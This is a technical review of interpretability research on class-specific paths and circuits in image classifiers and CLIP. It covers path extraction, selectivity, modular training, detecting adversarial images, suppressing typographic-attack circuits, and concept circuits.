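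These scores are probably too high, because the ImageNet test used the same 50 photographs that produced the paths, and for every test set Anani and colleagues report the path size that gave the best accuracy. When they repeated the procedure on the same photographs with new random deletions, the paths had an average similarity of 0.973. So 1,000 runs are enough to make the vote stable, but different photographs could still give a different path.

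### How can a path do better than the whole network?

A path that labels 94% of images correctly when the network labels only 7% correctly fails as an account of how the network classifies, because a faithful path should make the same mistakes as the network.

An even starker case appears in *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025). The researchers trained ten copies of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, each on a very uneven mix of classes, and repeatedly averaged their weights into one network. They then learned on-off gates for each class's path through the combined network. These are some of the results:

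| Class | Full network | Path alone | Network without the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Deer | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Frog | 69.3% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Bird | 82.1% | 100.0% | 28.0% |

The full network classified none of the cat pictures correctly, but a path of 41 channels classified all of them correctly. The test used only cat pictures, so this path, like those of Lin and colleagues, may label every picture "cat". The scores for certified paths have the same problem. Every ImageNet label is wrong for the pictures in ImageNet-O, so a score of 98% there means that the paths gave a particular wrong label more often than the full network did.

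Some of the learning may also have happened during the search for the path. The gates in the averaged network were trained on the correct labels. With hundreds of channels to switch on or off, the search may have put together a cat detector that the full network never used. Zhang trained masks on the network's own decisions instead, because training on the correct labels rewards a path for fixing the network's mistakes.

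A more interesting explanation is that the network contains what it needs to recognise cats, but signals from other channels overwhelm it. The averaged network provides some independent evidence for this. A simple classifier trained on the activations just before the output layer did much better than the network's own output, so information about the classes had survived the averaging and the output layer was using it badly. This still doesn't show that the network's information about cats is in the 41 channels.

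The last column of the table also can't show that the cat and deer paths were necessary, because the network had no accuracy on those classes to lose. For frogs, the drop from 69.3% to zero is evidence that the path was necessary. The network still scored 28% on birds without their path, as we would expect if it had a second, weaker way of recognising them.

### Large components and single neurons

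Whether a path is specific can depend on the size of its parts. Li and Subramani compared paths for six tasks, such as addition and multiple-choice science questions, in five language models. For each task, they extracted a path for each of 1,000 examples by keeping the top 10% of units. The task's path was the set of units that appeared in at least half of the examples' paths. They did this once with large components (attention heads and whole fully connected blocks) and once with single neurons inside the fully connected blocks. Each model had 234 to 1,188 of the large components and at least 229,000 neurons.

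To measure specificity, they took the loss of accuracy on a task when they removed its own path and subtracted the average loss when they removed another task's path:

| | Large components | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's path that lies in the task's path (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra damage from removing the task's own path | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The paths made of large components hardly varied from one example to the next, but removing another task's path did almost as much damage as removing the task's own, so these paths are little help in explaining what distinguishes one task from another. The neuron paths were much more specific to each task, but they left out about 96% of the neurons in a typical example's path, so they show little of how the model handles any particular example.

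The small gap for large components may partly be a floor effect. A fully connected block contains thousands of neurons, and removing several blocks could make a model fail at any task. If accuracy falls to zero whichever path is removed, the gap is also zero, even if the two paths do different things.

The extracted paths also depended heavily on the extraction method. Two methods applied to the same task gave component paths with a similarity of only 0.23, while the first of these methods applied to two different tasks gave paths with an average similarity of 0.56. Anyone comparing overlaps from studies that used different methods could easily mistake a difference between methods for a difference between tasks.

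Subtracting everything a path shares with others is a poor way to isolate its specific part, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* shows for language models. Edges common to all the paths for a language task kept 71.4% of the full path's accuracy in a model with 70 million weights, and 13.7% in one with 1.4 billion. The edges found for only one kind of input got nothing right on their own. They may still be useful, because they depend on the shared edges for their input, just as a whisker detector in an image classifier can't recognise a cat without the lower-layer detectors that feed it. In the smaller language model, the shared edges alone scored 29.5% and the full path 41.7%, so adding the other edges to the shared ones raised accuracy by about 12 points.

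These results come from language models, but the same choice between large and small parts arises in image classifiers, as the AlexNet filter for terriers and metal lines showed.

### What is a class path, then?

A path that passes a sufficiency test can recognise a class under particular conditions, including the images used, the size of the parts and what happens to the units outside the path. Other parts of the network may be able to do the same. To call the path the part that the network uses, we would also need to know that removing it does more harm than removing a similar random set, that this mainly harms its own class, and that the path makes the same mistakes as the network.

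Zhang's paths through a vision transformer come closest to meeting this standard. They agree with the network's decisions far more often than random paths do, including on pictures of other classes, and the restoration test links them to their own classes. The evidence is weaker for the convolutional networks, which are the source of most of the figures on depth and training.

Low overlap may also come from the extraction. If a network has two redundant whisker detectors, the extraction could choose one for the tabby cat path and the other for the tiger cat path. Researchers could check by swapping the detectors between the paths. If both paths still work, that difference between them came from the extraction.

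## Does separating the classes help a network classify?

Ordinary training rewards a network for giving the right labels, regardless of how much its class paths overlap. If the paths separate anyway, the separation may help the network classify, or it may be an unnecessary by-product. Researchers first studied this in single units, by testing whether a network depends most on its most specialised ones.

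### Removing one unit at a time

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that a unit's class selectivity, meaning how strongly it favors one class over the others, is a poor guide to its importance. They switched off one channel at a time (or one unit, in a fully connected network) and measured how much the test loss rose. In a network trained on MNIST, the rank correlation between selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so more selective channels tended to matter less.

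Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and in later layers selectivity and importance were unrelated. Pooling the layers may also have contributed, because selectivity rose with depth and removing early channels did more damage. The pooled channels would therefore show a negative correlation even if selectivity and importance were unrelated within every layer.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied that average accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. They studied an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, in which one channel of the fifth convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing that channel lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms.

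Both papers can be right because a large loss in a few classes barely changes average accuracy. A loss of 38 points spread over 365 classes lowers the average by 0.1 points, so these two classes account for about half of the overall drop. If removing a channel that helps a little with everything lowered accuracy by 1 point in every class, overall accuracy would also fall by 1 point. That is five times as much as for the bed channel, yet no class would lose much accuracy. The general channel is more important by the measure of Morcos and colleagues, but the bed channel is more important for recognising youth hostels.

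Zhou and colleagues found that, in general, the more selective a channel was, the less its removal hurt overall accuracy and the more it hurt the worst-affected class. For over half of the channels in the fifth layer, removing that channel alone lowered accuracy for some class by more than 10 points. The largest of 365 changes will look big partly by luck, but luck alone probably wouldn't produce a drop of more than 10 points. With 200 test images per class, if removing a channel changed the result for a random 5% of images, for better as often as for worse, the largest drop would be around 5 points. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes a similar mixture, with some units that matter for most classes, some for a few, and some for none.

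These experiments test what a trained network needs, so they can't show whether it would have done just as well had it never developed selective units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) makes this objection and cites an experiment in which removing many units together suggested that selectivity is mildly beneficial.

Specialisation can also move between layers. Zhou and colleagues trained another AlexNet with dropout on the fifth layer, switching off a random half of its channels at each training step. Single channels in that layer became much less important to any one class, but channels in the fourth layer became more important. The network was also 2% less accurate.

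### Training with more or less selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided this limit of removal experiments by changing selectivity during training. They added a term to the usual loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_c y_c \log \hat{y}_c \;-\; \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

The first part is the ordinary cross-entropy, where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat{y}_c$ is the predicted probability. $\mu_{SI}$ is the selectivity index averaged over the channels in each layer and then over all layers except the output layer. The loss rewards selectivity when α is positive and penalises it when α is negative. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

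| Network and dataset | Ordinary selectivity | Reduced to | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 points |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | none |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 0.09 | none |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 0.01 | about −2 points |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | about 0.07 | −0.5 points |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | about 0.03 | about −1 point |

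So these networks could lose most of their selectivity with little or no drop in accuracy. Raising selectivity hurt accuracy much more. In ResNet-18, even the smallest reward for selectivity lowered accuracy, and with α = 5 accuracy fell from 52% to about 25%. In ResNet-20, the reward also left many units permanently at zero. Leavitt and Morcos replaced ReLU with a version that lets part of each negative value through, which made these units active again, but accuracy still fell sharply.

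A shortage of channels could explain the collapse. The first layers of ResNet-18 have 64 channels, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes. If every channel responded to only one class, at least 136 classes would have no channel in those layers.

A network might also avoid the penalty by moving its selectivity into combinations of units. Suppose two units have activations of 3 and 2 for cats, and 2 and 3 for everything else. The first has a selectivity of only 0.2, and the second is close to 0. But a unit in the next layer that subtracts the second from the first gets 1 for cats and −1 for everything else, so after ReLU it responds only to cats. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the combinations of units with the highest selectivity. These also became less selective under the penalty, except in the last two convolutional layers of each ResNet, where the penalty made little difference. Near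 the output, the networks therefore seem to have kept class-specific signals in combinations of units.

The penalty's effect also depended on which layers it applied to. Penalizing only the first three layers improved ResNet-18 and had little effect on ResNet-20. When the penalty applied only to the last three, it improved ResNet-18 by less than half a point and made ResNet-20 worse. Selectivity is therefore more useful late in the network, which is consistent with the routing view.

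The gain on Tiny ImageNet may not carry over to larger tasks, since Ranadive and colleagues found that penalising selectivity from the start lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet. Whether selectivity helps also depends partly on the test images. They cite later work by Leavitt and Morcos in which higher selectivity made networks more resistant to adversarial examples but less resistant to natural distortions of the image.

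### Fewer weights, more general channels

In *Sparse Networks from Scratch*, Dettmers and Zettlemoyer (2019) found that a network with few weights was less specialised than one with many, even though class paths are sparse. They kept most weights at zero throughout training. After each pass through the data, they deleted the smallest remaining weights and restored an equal number of missing ones, choosing those that would have reduced the error most consistently.

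They then added up each channel's activation separately for each class and took the largest class's share of the total. On CIFAR-10, this share is 10% for a channel that responds equally to all ten classes. A channel whose activation averages 3 for cats and 1 for each other class has a share of 3/12 = 25%. They compared ordinary networks with sparse ones that had just enough weights to be equally accurate, which was 50% of the weights for an AlexNet and 5% for a VGG-16.

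Channels in the sparse networks were less specialised, especially in deeper layers. The evidence was strong for VGG-16 and a wide ResNet, but weaker for AlexNet (p = 0.035). A network with few weights may have to use each channel for more classes.

Some channels in the sparse networks had lost all their weights, which could also explain the result. An empty channel has the same output for every picture, so it would count as completely unspecialised, and Dettmers and Zettlemoyer don't mention leaving such channels out. In VGG-16, skipping them would have saved about a quarter of the computation, so there were enough to matter. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer later moved the analysis to an appendix and stopped treating it as a main result.

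### Filters reserved for a class

Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, let the network learn which classes each filter in its last convolutional layer should serve. The penalties and rewards of Leavitt and Morcos don't determine this assignment. Each filter had a gate between 0 and 1 for every class. In one of every three passes through the CIFAR-10 training data, Liang and colleagues multiplied each filter's output by its gate for the image's correct class. A filter assigned only to cats then passed on its signal only for cat pictures. A penalty kept the gates sparse, and each filter had to have a gate of 1 for at least one class.

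The gated passes use the correct label, so the output layer could identify the class from the silent filters alone. A fair test therefore measures accuracy without the gates, which is how the finished network runs. On this test, a ResNet-20 trained with gates scored 91.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.7% after ordinary training. A ResNet-18 trained with gates scored 67.8% on ImageNet, compared with 69.8% after ordinary training.

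The number of filters may explain the difference. With 64 filters for ten classes, the gates for each CIFAR-10 class added up to about 6.4 filters. ResNet-18 has 512 filters in its last layer for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the gates for the average class added up to 0.8 of a filter.

The reserved filters were necessary for their classes on CIFAR-10. When Liang and colleagues removed the filters assigned to planes, the network could no longer recognise planes. An ordinary network could still recognise them after losing the 10% of its filters that were most active for planes. However, only one layer is separated by class, and all classes still share the layers below it.

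### A code fixed before training

Avranas and Kountouris (2022), in *Towards Disentangling Information Paths with Coded ResNeXt*, separated the classes in several layers of a ResNeXt, which is a ResNet whose blocks each add up the outputs of many small parallel branches. Before training, they gave each class a code of ones and zeros that determines which branches it should use. On CIFAR-10, for example, a class uses all ten branches in the first stage, five in the second and three in the third.

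To enforce the code, they first rescale the branch outputs in a block so that their average energy (the mean of the squared values) is 1. They then add this loss for each block:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(r E_n - w_n\right)^4$$

Here $N$ is the number of branches, $E_n$ is the energy of branch $n$, $w_n$ is its digit in the code, and $r$ is the share of branches the class should use. If three of ten branches should be active, the loss is zero when each of those three has an energy of 10/3 and the rest have none. Avranas and Kountouris also switch off random branches during training so that branches don't depend on one another.

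The codes ignore what the classes look like, so cats might share more branches with trucks than with dogs. Accuracy still improved:

| Dataset | Ordinary ResNeXt | Coded ResNeXt | Weights in one class's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.66% | 94.41% | 38% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.86% | 78.76% | 27% |
| ImageNet | 79.50% | 80.24% | 35% |

The gain may not come from the separation itself, because the ordinary ResNeXt also lacks the rescaling and the random switching-off. Comparing different codes is more informative. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 78.8% when each class used 20, 8 and then 4 of the 20 branches in the three stages. It fell to 77.9% when each class used 8 in every stage, and to 76.7% when the order was 4, 8 and 20. Separating the classes early was therefore about two points worse than separating them late.

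Strict separation also reduced accuracy. The loss raises each error to the fourth power, so it penalizes small departures from the code only lightly. An error of 0.5 adds 0.06, compared with 0.25 if the error is squared. With squared errors, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.4% to 93.1%, below that of the ordinary network. With absolute errors, it fell to 87.1%.

A class's path through the coded network can detect that class without further training. On CIFAR-10, the average path recognised 77% of its class's images, and 93% of its positive answers were correct. With the same procedure, the figures for an ordinary ResNeXt were 56% and 13%, as expected for a network whose branches were not trained to follow a code. Yu and colleagues got much better detectors from an ordinary VGG-16 by choosing the filters to suit each class.

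A silent branch can still carry information about the class. When Avranas and Kountouris joined the branch outputs side by side instead of adding them, fewer than 20% of the detectors' positive answers were right. Joining the outputs, unlike adding them, shows which branches are silent. The next block could use that information to classify, so removing the silent branches disrupted that block.

### Training a network to split into modules

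Qi, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Modularizing while Training*, let the network choose its own division. They attach a small extra layer to each convolutional layer. For each image, it produces a mask with one number between 0 and 1 for every filter, and the network multiplies the filter's output by that number. The loss becomes

$$L_{ce} + \alpha L_{ch} + \beta L_{cp}$$

where $L_{ce}$ is the cross-entropy. $L_{ch}$ is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between masks for images of the same class, and $L_{cp}$ is the average similarity between masks for different classes. If two cat pictures have the masks (0.9, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, 0.9, 0) and a dog picture has (0, 0, 0.9), the cat masks have a similarity of 0.99 to each other and 0 to the dog mask, so both added losses are close to zero. After training, the module for a class consists of the filters that more than 90% of its images use.

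For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, each module had 17% of the filters on average, and the full network's accuracy fell from 92.3% to 90.9%. Across two networks and two datasets, the modules kept 20.5% of the filters, and average accuracy fell from 94.3% to 93.3%.

Qi and colleagues also used two other convolutional networks to compare the method with their earlier CNNSplitter, which splits a network after training. The average Jaccard similarity between modules was 0.58 with CNNSplitter and 0.22 with the newer method. But the newer method's modules were also smaller, containing 15% of the filters instead of 57%, which lowers the overlap expected by chance from 0.40 to 0.08. Most of the improvement therefore comes from smaller modules. Even with a penalty on overlap, the modules overlapped more than random modules of the same size would.

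The VGG-16 results suggest that nearly every class uses the same small core of filters, and that most other filters serve only one or two classes. Together, the ten CIFAR-10 modules use 94% of the filters, while ten random modules of the same size would cover only about 85%. Yet two modules have a similarity of 0.18, about twice the chance level. Part of the core is probably in the first layer, because the extra layer there receives only the picture's average red, green and blue, which can hardly distinguish a cat from a dog.

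In *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (2024), Ngo, Hassan and colleagues dropped the masks and applied similar losses directly to the activations. These losses make activations sparse, similar within a class and different between classes. Compared with earlier methods, their modules had up to 24 times fewer weights and up to 37 times less overlap, though these are best cases, and much smaller modules would overlap less anyway. The networks also kept their accuracy, so the accuracy that Qi and colleagues lost may be due to their method rather than to separating the classes.

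### When does separation cost accuracy?

Accuracy drops most when classes have to separate early or when each unit has to serve a single class. Coded ResNeXt did worse with early separation, and rewarding selectivity harmed every network that Leavitt and Morcos tested, even when they restricted the reward to the last three layers. Classes can partially separate in later layers without lowering accuracy if they may share units in different combinations. If each class uses 8 of 32 branches, there are over 10 million possible combinations, enough for 1,000 classes, whereas giving each class its own branch would allow only 32 classes.

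These experiments don't show that ordinary training separates classes, or that networks benefit when it does. An added loss produced the separation, and its small effect on accuracy means only that the networks had enough capacity for it. An equally accurate network could have used the same filters for every class, and the ordinary loss would not favour either solution. The imposed arrangement can also be quite different from the one ordinary training produces. Coded ResNeXt works with arbitrary codes, whereas in ordinarily trained vision transformers similar classes share more of their paths.

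Qi and colleagues report that ordinary networks use most of their filters for every image, but they count a filter as used if its output is non-zero at even one position. By that standard, two classes could rely on quite different filters and still appear to use the same ones.

Leavitt and Morcos come closest to testing whether ordinary specialisation is useful, because they reduced the specialisation that training normally produces. But they changed the selectivity of units, which is different from the overlap of paths. Classes can reach the same unselective unit through different connections, as with the AlexNet filter for terriers and metal lines, so the least selective networks in their study could still have had separate class paths.

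## What do class paths explain about a network's decisions?

Class paths can help locate where a network makes a mistake. Wang and colleagues made VGG-16 misclassify a photograph of a tabby cat as a car wheel by altering it in ten tiny steps, each of which pushed the network towards that label. They then learned gates for the original photograph, the altered one and 50 ordinary pictures of car wheels, and compared the gates layer by layer.

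In the lower layers, the altered picture's gates resembled the tabby's. Higher up they became less like the tabby's and more like those of car wheels. Some drift was unavoidable, because gates that preserve the label "car wheel" must support it near the output. But the drift began in the intermediate layers, well before the output. When the target was "tiger cat" instead, the drift was barely visible, presumably because the paths for the two kinds of cat overlap so much.

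Qiu and colleagues found a similar pattern in AlexNet with backward tracing. Altered images had less of their path inside the predicted class's path than ordinary images did, and the largest drop was at the boundary between the convolutional and fully connected layers. Different attacks produced almost the same pattern.

The drop is largest in the middle layers, probably because the altered tabby's path has more in common with the paths of real car wheels at both ends of the network. In the early layers, the altered tabby still has its edges and colours, which many classes use. In the last layers, tracing starts from the "car wheel" unit, so the path begins among connections that real car wheels also use.

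### Detecting altered images

Qiu and colleagues turned this into a detector by tracing two paths for every image, one from the predicted class and one from the class with the second-highest value. In an altered image, the second class is often the correct one, so the second path fits its class unusually well. If $J_l$ is the share of the first path that lies inside its class path in layer $l$, and $J'_l$ is the same share for the second path, the image's score is

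$$\tilde{J} = \sum_l \omega_l J_l - \sum_l \omega'_l J'_l$$

Qiu and colleagues learned the non-negative weights $\omega_l$ and $\omega'_l$ from examples. Suppose there is only one layer and both weights are 1. An ordinary cat picture might have 95% of its first path inside the cat path and 70% of its second path inside the dog path, which gives a score of 0.25. An altered cat picture labelled "car wheel" might have 75% of its first path inside the car wheel path and 90% of its second path inside the cat path, which gives −0.15. A threshold of 0 would separate the two pictures.

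The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen altered image scores lower than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. An attack is targeted if it is meant to produce a particular wrong label, and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

| Network | Attacks | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Untargeted | 0.92–0.95 |
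| AlexNet | Most untargeted | 0.85–0.86 |
| ResNet-50 | Most untargeted | 0.88–0.89 |
| AlexNet | One targeted | 0.94 |

One untargeted attack, which repeatedly changes every pixel slightly, was harder to detect, with an AUC of 0.82. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on their gates and reached AUCs of 0.88 to 0.92, but they left out untargeted attacks because these usually move an image to a class similar to its original one, and the paths of similar classes are hard to tell apart.

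If the scores of ordinary and altered images followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.86 that wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary images would catch only about 45% of the altered ones. With an AUC of 0.95, it would catch about 75%. The detector also flags images of random noise (AUC 0.91 on AlexNet), so an unaltered image can score low because it is unlike the training images.

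These attacks tried only to change the label. Qiu and colleagues report no test against attackers who know about the detector and also try to evade it. Such an attacker could look for an alteration that also brings the activations close to those of a real car wheel, which should move the image path back inside the class path. Slightly larger alterations can defeat an earlier detector, MagNet, as Qiu and colleagues mention, so the danger is real. Their scores therefore don't show how well the detector would protect a system whose defences are public.

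### Turning down the text circuit in CLIP

If a path contributes to a mistake, weakening it should reduce the mistake. The best evidence comes from attacks on CLIP-family networks such as OpenCLIP. These networks learn to recognise written words as well as objects, so the word "Goose" written over an image of a cat can make them label the cat a goose.

Żukowska and colleagues looked for the path that the misleading text takes. They compared each picture with and without the text, using the same patching procedure as for their class paths, and kept the edges that carried the text's effect. For each component on this path, they then averaged the difference that the text made to its activations. This gives a direction $v$ that roughly represents "misleading text is present". When the network runs on a new picture, they subtract part of that direction from the component's output $h$:

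$$h' = h - \alpha \max(0, c)\, v, \qquad c = \frac{h \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}$$

If $h$ is (3, 4) and $v$ is (1, 0), then $c$ is 3. At full strength (α = 1) the output becomes (0, 4), and at half strength it becomes (1.5, 4). If $c$ is negative, the output does not change.

| Text added to the picture | Attack success | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy on attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 39.1% → 2.8% | 57.0% → 55.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% |
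| Small | 39.4% → 1.6% | 57.1% → 55.7% | 34.7% → 49.1% |
| In a border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 57.1% → 49.9% | 34.4% → 45.0% |

The defence lowers accuracy on clean pictures by about one point when it targets text written over the picture, and by about seven when it targets text in a border. It also doesn't fully restore accuracy on attacked pictures, perhaps because the text hides part of the object or because the subtraction removes some useful information. Random paths of the same size did not give the same protection, so the result depends on finding the right edges.

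Żukowska and colleagues tested a network with captions that had been manipulated by inserting words about danger. When they weakened the class paths for rifles, assault rifles and revolvers, the rate at which the network retrieved the manipulated captions fell from 11.7% to about 5%, and its ability to find the correct captions hardly changed.

In *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) tried a narrower version of the text defence. They tested whether CLIP could tell red traffic lights from green ones when text on the picture named the other colour. Accuracy was only 3%, against 50% for guessing, so CLIP nearly always gave the colour named in the text. Switching off a text circuit with 6% of the edges in one layer raised accuracy to 87%. They tried several layers and circuit sizes, so some of this gain may come from choosing the best setting.

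All such defences assume that the weakness is in one part of the network, an assumption that *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) states explicitly. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) provides some support for it, reporting that individual attention heads deal overwhelmingly with either written words or the shapes of objects.

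The depth at which the text matters is less clear. In *Dyslexify* (2025), simple classifiers trained on each layer's activations suddenly became able to identify the written word in the second half of CLIP's layers, while information about the object built up gradually. Yet Żukowska and colleagues blocked the attack by intervening only in early layers. These findings can both be true if the early edges carry strokes and letter shapes that later layers combine into words.

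### Auditing the routes that images take

The experiments described so far start from a known mistake. Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, describe a way to look for problems that aren't known in advance. At each of several layers, they group the training images by their activations and number the groups. An image's "cluster path" is the list of groups it falls into, one per layer, such as 2→5→1. This path summarizes activations rather than picking out units or connections, so it can't be switched off like the other paths in this reference.

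As a test, they trained a network to distinguish cats from dogs after adding a red patch to 90% of the cats and a blue patch to 90% of the dogs. The network was right 96.5% of the time, but only 54% when the patch colours were random. Three cluster paths covered nearly all of the 10,000 images analysed:

| Cluster path | Images | Cats | Dogs | Patch colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | Almost all blue |
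| 1→0→0→0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | Almost all red |
| 1→0→0→2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | Mixed |

Someone who knew nothing about the patches would probably still notice them after looking at a few pictures from each path, but real shortcuts are rarely this obvious. In a network that classifies hair colour, one path contained mostly darker blond women in front of warm-coloured backgrounds, along with several brown-haired people whom the network had wrongly labelled blond. The backgrounds may have caused these errors, but Kroeger and Bindschaedler say that their method finds correlations, not causes. Changing the backgrounds and running the pictures through the network again would test whether they did.

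A second model given only the cluster path predicted the hair network's answer 81% of the time with five groups in the last layer and about 90% of the time with fifteen. With five groups, using the last layer alone gave 71% agreement, so the earlier layers add information.

Cluster paths can also change before the predicted label does. When Kroeger and Bindschaedler rotated, shifted and rescaled faces by the largest amounts they tried, about 23% of the cluster assignments changed, but accuracy was still 90%.

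The method becomes less practical for large networks. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the training images followed 28,712 different cluster paths through just four layers. The 1,000 most common paths covered 47% of the images, so an auditor who inspected all 1,000 would still miss more than half of the images.

### Where a class is processed, and what happens there

A path can be accurate, necessary and useful for fixing mistakes without showing what the network computes. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) reports that removing 15 of ResNet-50's 22,720 filters significantly lowered accuracy on a chosen class. This identifies filters that matter for the class, but it doesn't show whether they detect the object's shape, its colour or the place where people usually photograph it.

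A class usually contains several visual patterns, so its label is not enough to identify what its path detects. Wang and colleagues grouped the ImageNet pictures of tench by their gates. One group showed the fish from the side, and another showed anglers squatting and holding their catch. A path merged from all of these pictures may include detectors for hands and faces as well as fins, which the name "tench path" doesn't make clear.

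Units can also be ambiguous. If a unit responds to both hairy dogs and mazes, we can't tell from its presence in a dog breed's path which of the two responses contributes to the decision. Two paths may share such a unit for unrelated reasons, as with the AlexNet filter for terriers and metal lines.

### Splitting a unit by its inputs

*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) separates a unit's different meanings by taking the 100 images that activate it most and calculating, for each image, how much each unit in the layer below contributes to that activation. If the unit has two meanings, these contributions should form two groups.

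Suppose the dog-and-maze unit takes its input from a fur detector and a line detector:

| Picture | From the fur detector | From the line detector | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Dog 2 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Maze 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Maze 2 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The unit has the same activation for all four pictures, but the contributions divide them clearly into dogs and mazes. Dreyer and colleagues replace the unit with two "virtual" units, one for each group, and assign each new picture to the closer group. In ResNet-50, they found a real unit that responds to both lipstick and boars, and they split it this way.

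Splitting units by their inputs gave clearer groups than splitting them by the activations of the whole layer. Those activations reflect everything in the picture, including objects unrelated to the unit. But Dreyer and colleagues used CLIP rather than people to judge how similar the pictures in the groups were. The procedure also produces as many groups as the researcher asks for, even if the unit has only one meaning, so someone has to check that the groups differ.

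### Following concepts through the layers

A concept may also be spread over many units, and then splitting single units won't isolate it. In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) therefore define a concept as a typical pattern of activations across a whole layer. They cut 50 pictures of a class into regions, run the regions through the network and group those with similar activations. A group might contain wheels or patches of grass.

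They then measure how strongly a concept in one layer supports a concept in a later one. For each region that belongs to the later concept, they calculate whether nudging the activations towards the earlier concept would bring the region closer to the later one. The link's strength is the share of regions for which it would. If a nudge towards "wheel" helps for 45 of 50 regions showing a wheel on a road, the link's strength is 0.9.

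In a network trained on ImageNet, the concept diagram for the class "jay" shows bird parts and branches combining into whole birds and backgrounds. Near the output, one concept contains blue jays and another contains other jays, although the label doesn't distinguish them. The background concepts also contribute strongly to the final answer. A class path would include units for all of these concepts, but wouldn't show which units are for the bird and which are for the branch.

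The number of concepts per class peaked at around 20, about a third of the way through the networks studied, and fell to about two in the last layer, typically the object and its background. The low final count may partly result from how the method divides images into regions. In the last stage of ResNet-50, the average region covers 48% of the image, which leaves little room for anything except a foreground and a background.

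Kowal and colleagues also used the diagrams to study why ResNet-50 mislabelled a tricycle as a rickshaw. The wheels and handlebars matched concepts from the tricycle diagram, but from the second of the four studied layers onwards, the folding hood and the background matched rickshaw concepts. This is much more informative than knowing only that the picture took the rickshaw path, but the researchers didn't remove the hood to confirm that it caused the error.

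### Are class paths made of concept paths?

Rajaram and colleagues tested this with artificial classes whose parts they knew. Each picture combined photographs from two ImageNet classes, and the correct label named both, such as "tabby-pajama" or "tabby-joystick". They fine-tuned an Inception network on 20 such combinations and extracted a circuit for each part and each combined class. To find a circuit, they scored the links between neighbouring layers by activation times gradient, then repeatedly adjusted which units they selected so that the chosen units were strongly connected.

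The circuit for "tabby-pajama" overlapped heavily with the tabby and pajama circuits put together. Interventions gave even better evidence of this kind of combination. When Rajaram and colleagues blocked the sports car circuit and showed the network a sports car with a loafer, it was about equally likely to choose any of the classes that included a loafer. Apparently, it could still recognise the loafer but not the car. An explanation in terms of parts should work this way, but here the labels forced the network to recognise two separate things, and nothing similar forces it to divide a dog into ears and fur.

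In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) look for concepts in ordinary photographs without starting from a class. They begin with units that are unusually active for the picture and trace connections forward to later units. To count as a connection, switching off the earlier unit must clearly lower the later one's activation, and the two must respond strongly to many of the same images. If six of the ten images that most activate the first unit are also among the top ten for the second, their overlap is 0.6.

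Kwon and colleagues found 17 circuits for a photograph of a scoreboard, including ones for the sky, flags and a clock. Removing the circuits found for a picture lowered ResNet-50's average output value from 17.2 to 6.4, while removing the same number of units from outside the circuits lowered it only to 16.1. They also found that tanks, minibuses and moving vans share a circuit for wheels, and that daisies and peacocks share one for a radiating pattern. Such circuits could explain why two class paths overlap, and the daisy and peacock example suggests that a similar appearance can be enough even when the classes are unrelated in meaning.

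### Sparse autoencoders

A newer approach is to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find the features. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual form:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations in a layer, $z$ is a much longer list of features, σ is a function such as ReLU, and $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction of the activations from the features. Training makes $\hat{h}$ close to $h$ while a penalty keeps most features at zero.

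The penalty separates the meanings. Suppose one unit responds to dogs and mazes and another to dogs and mops, and a dog picture gives both an activation of 3. The autoencoder could rebuild these activations from a maze feature and a mop feature, but the penalty favours using a single dog feature.

Researchers who study circuits in language models have been moving from single units to these features. But there are so many features that testing each one by intervention takes a great deal of compute.

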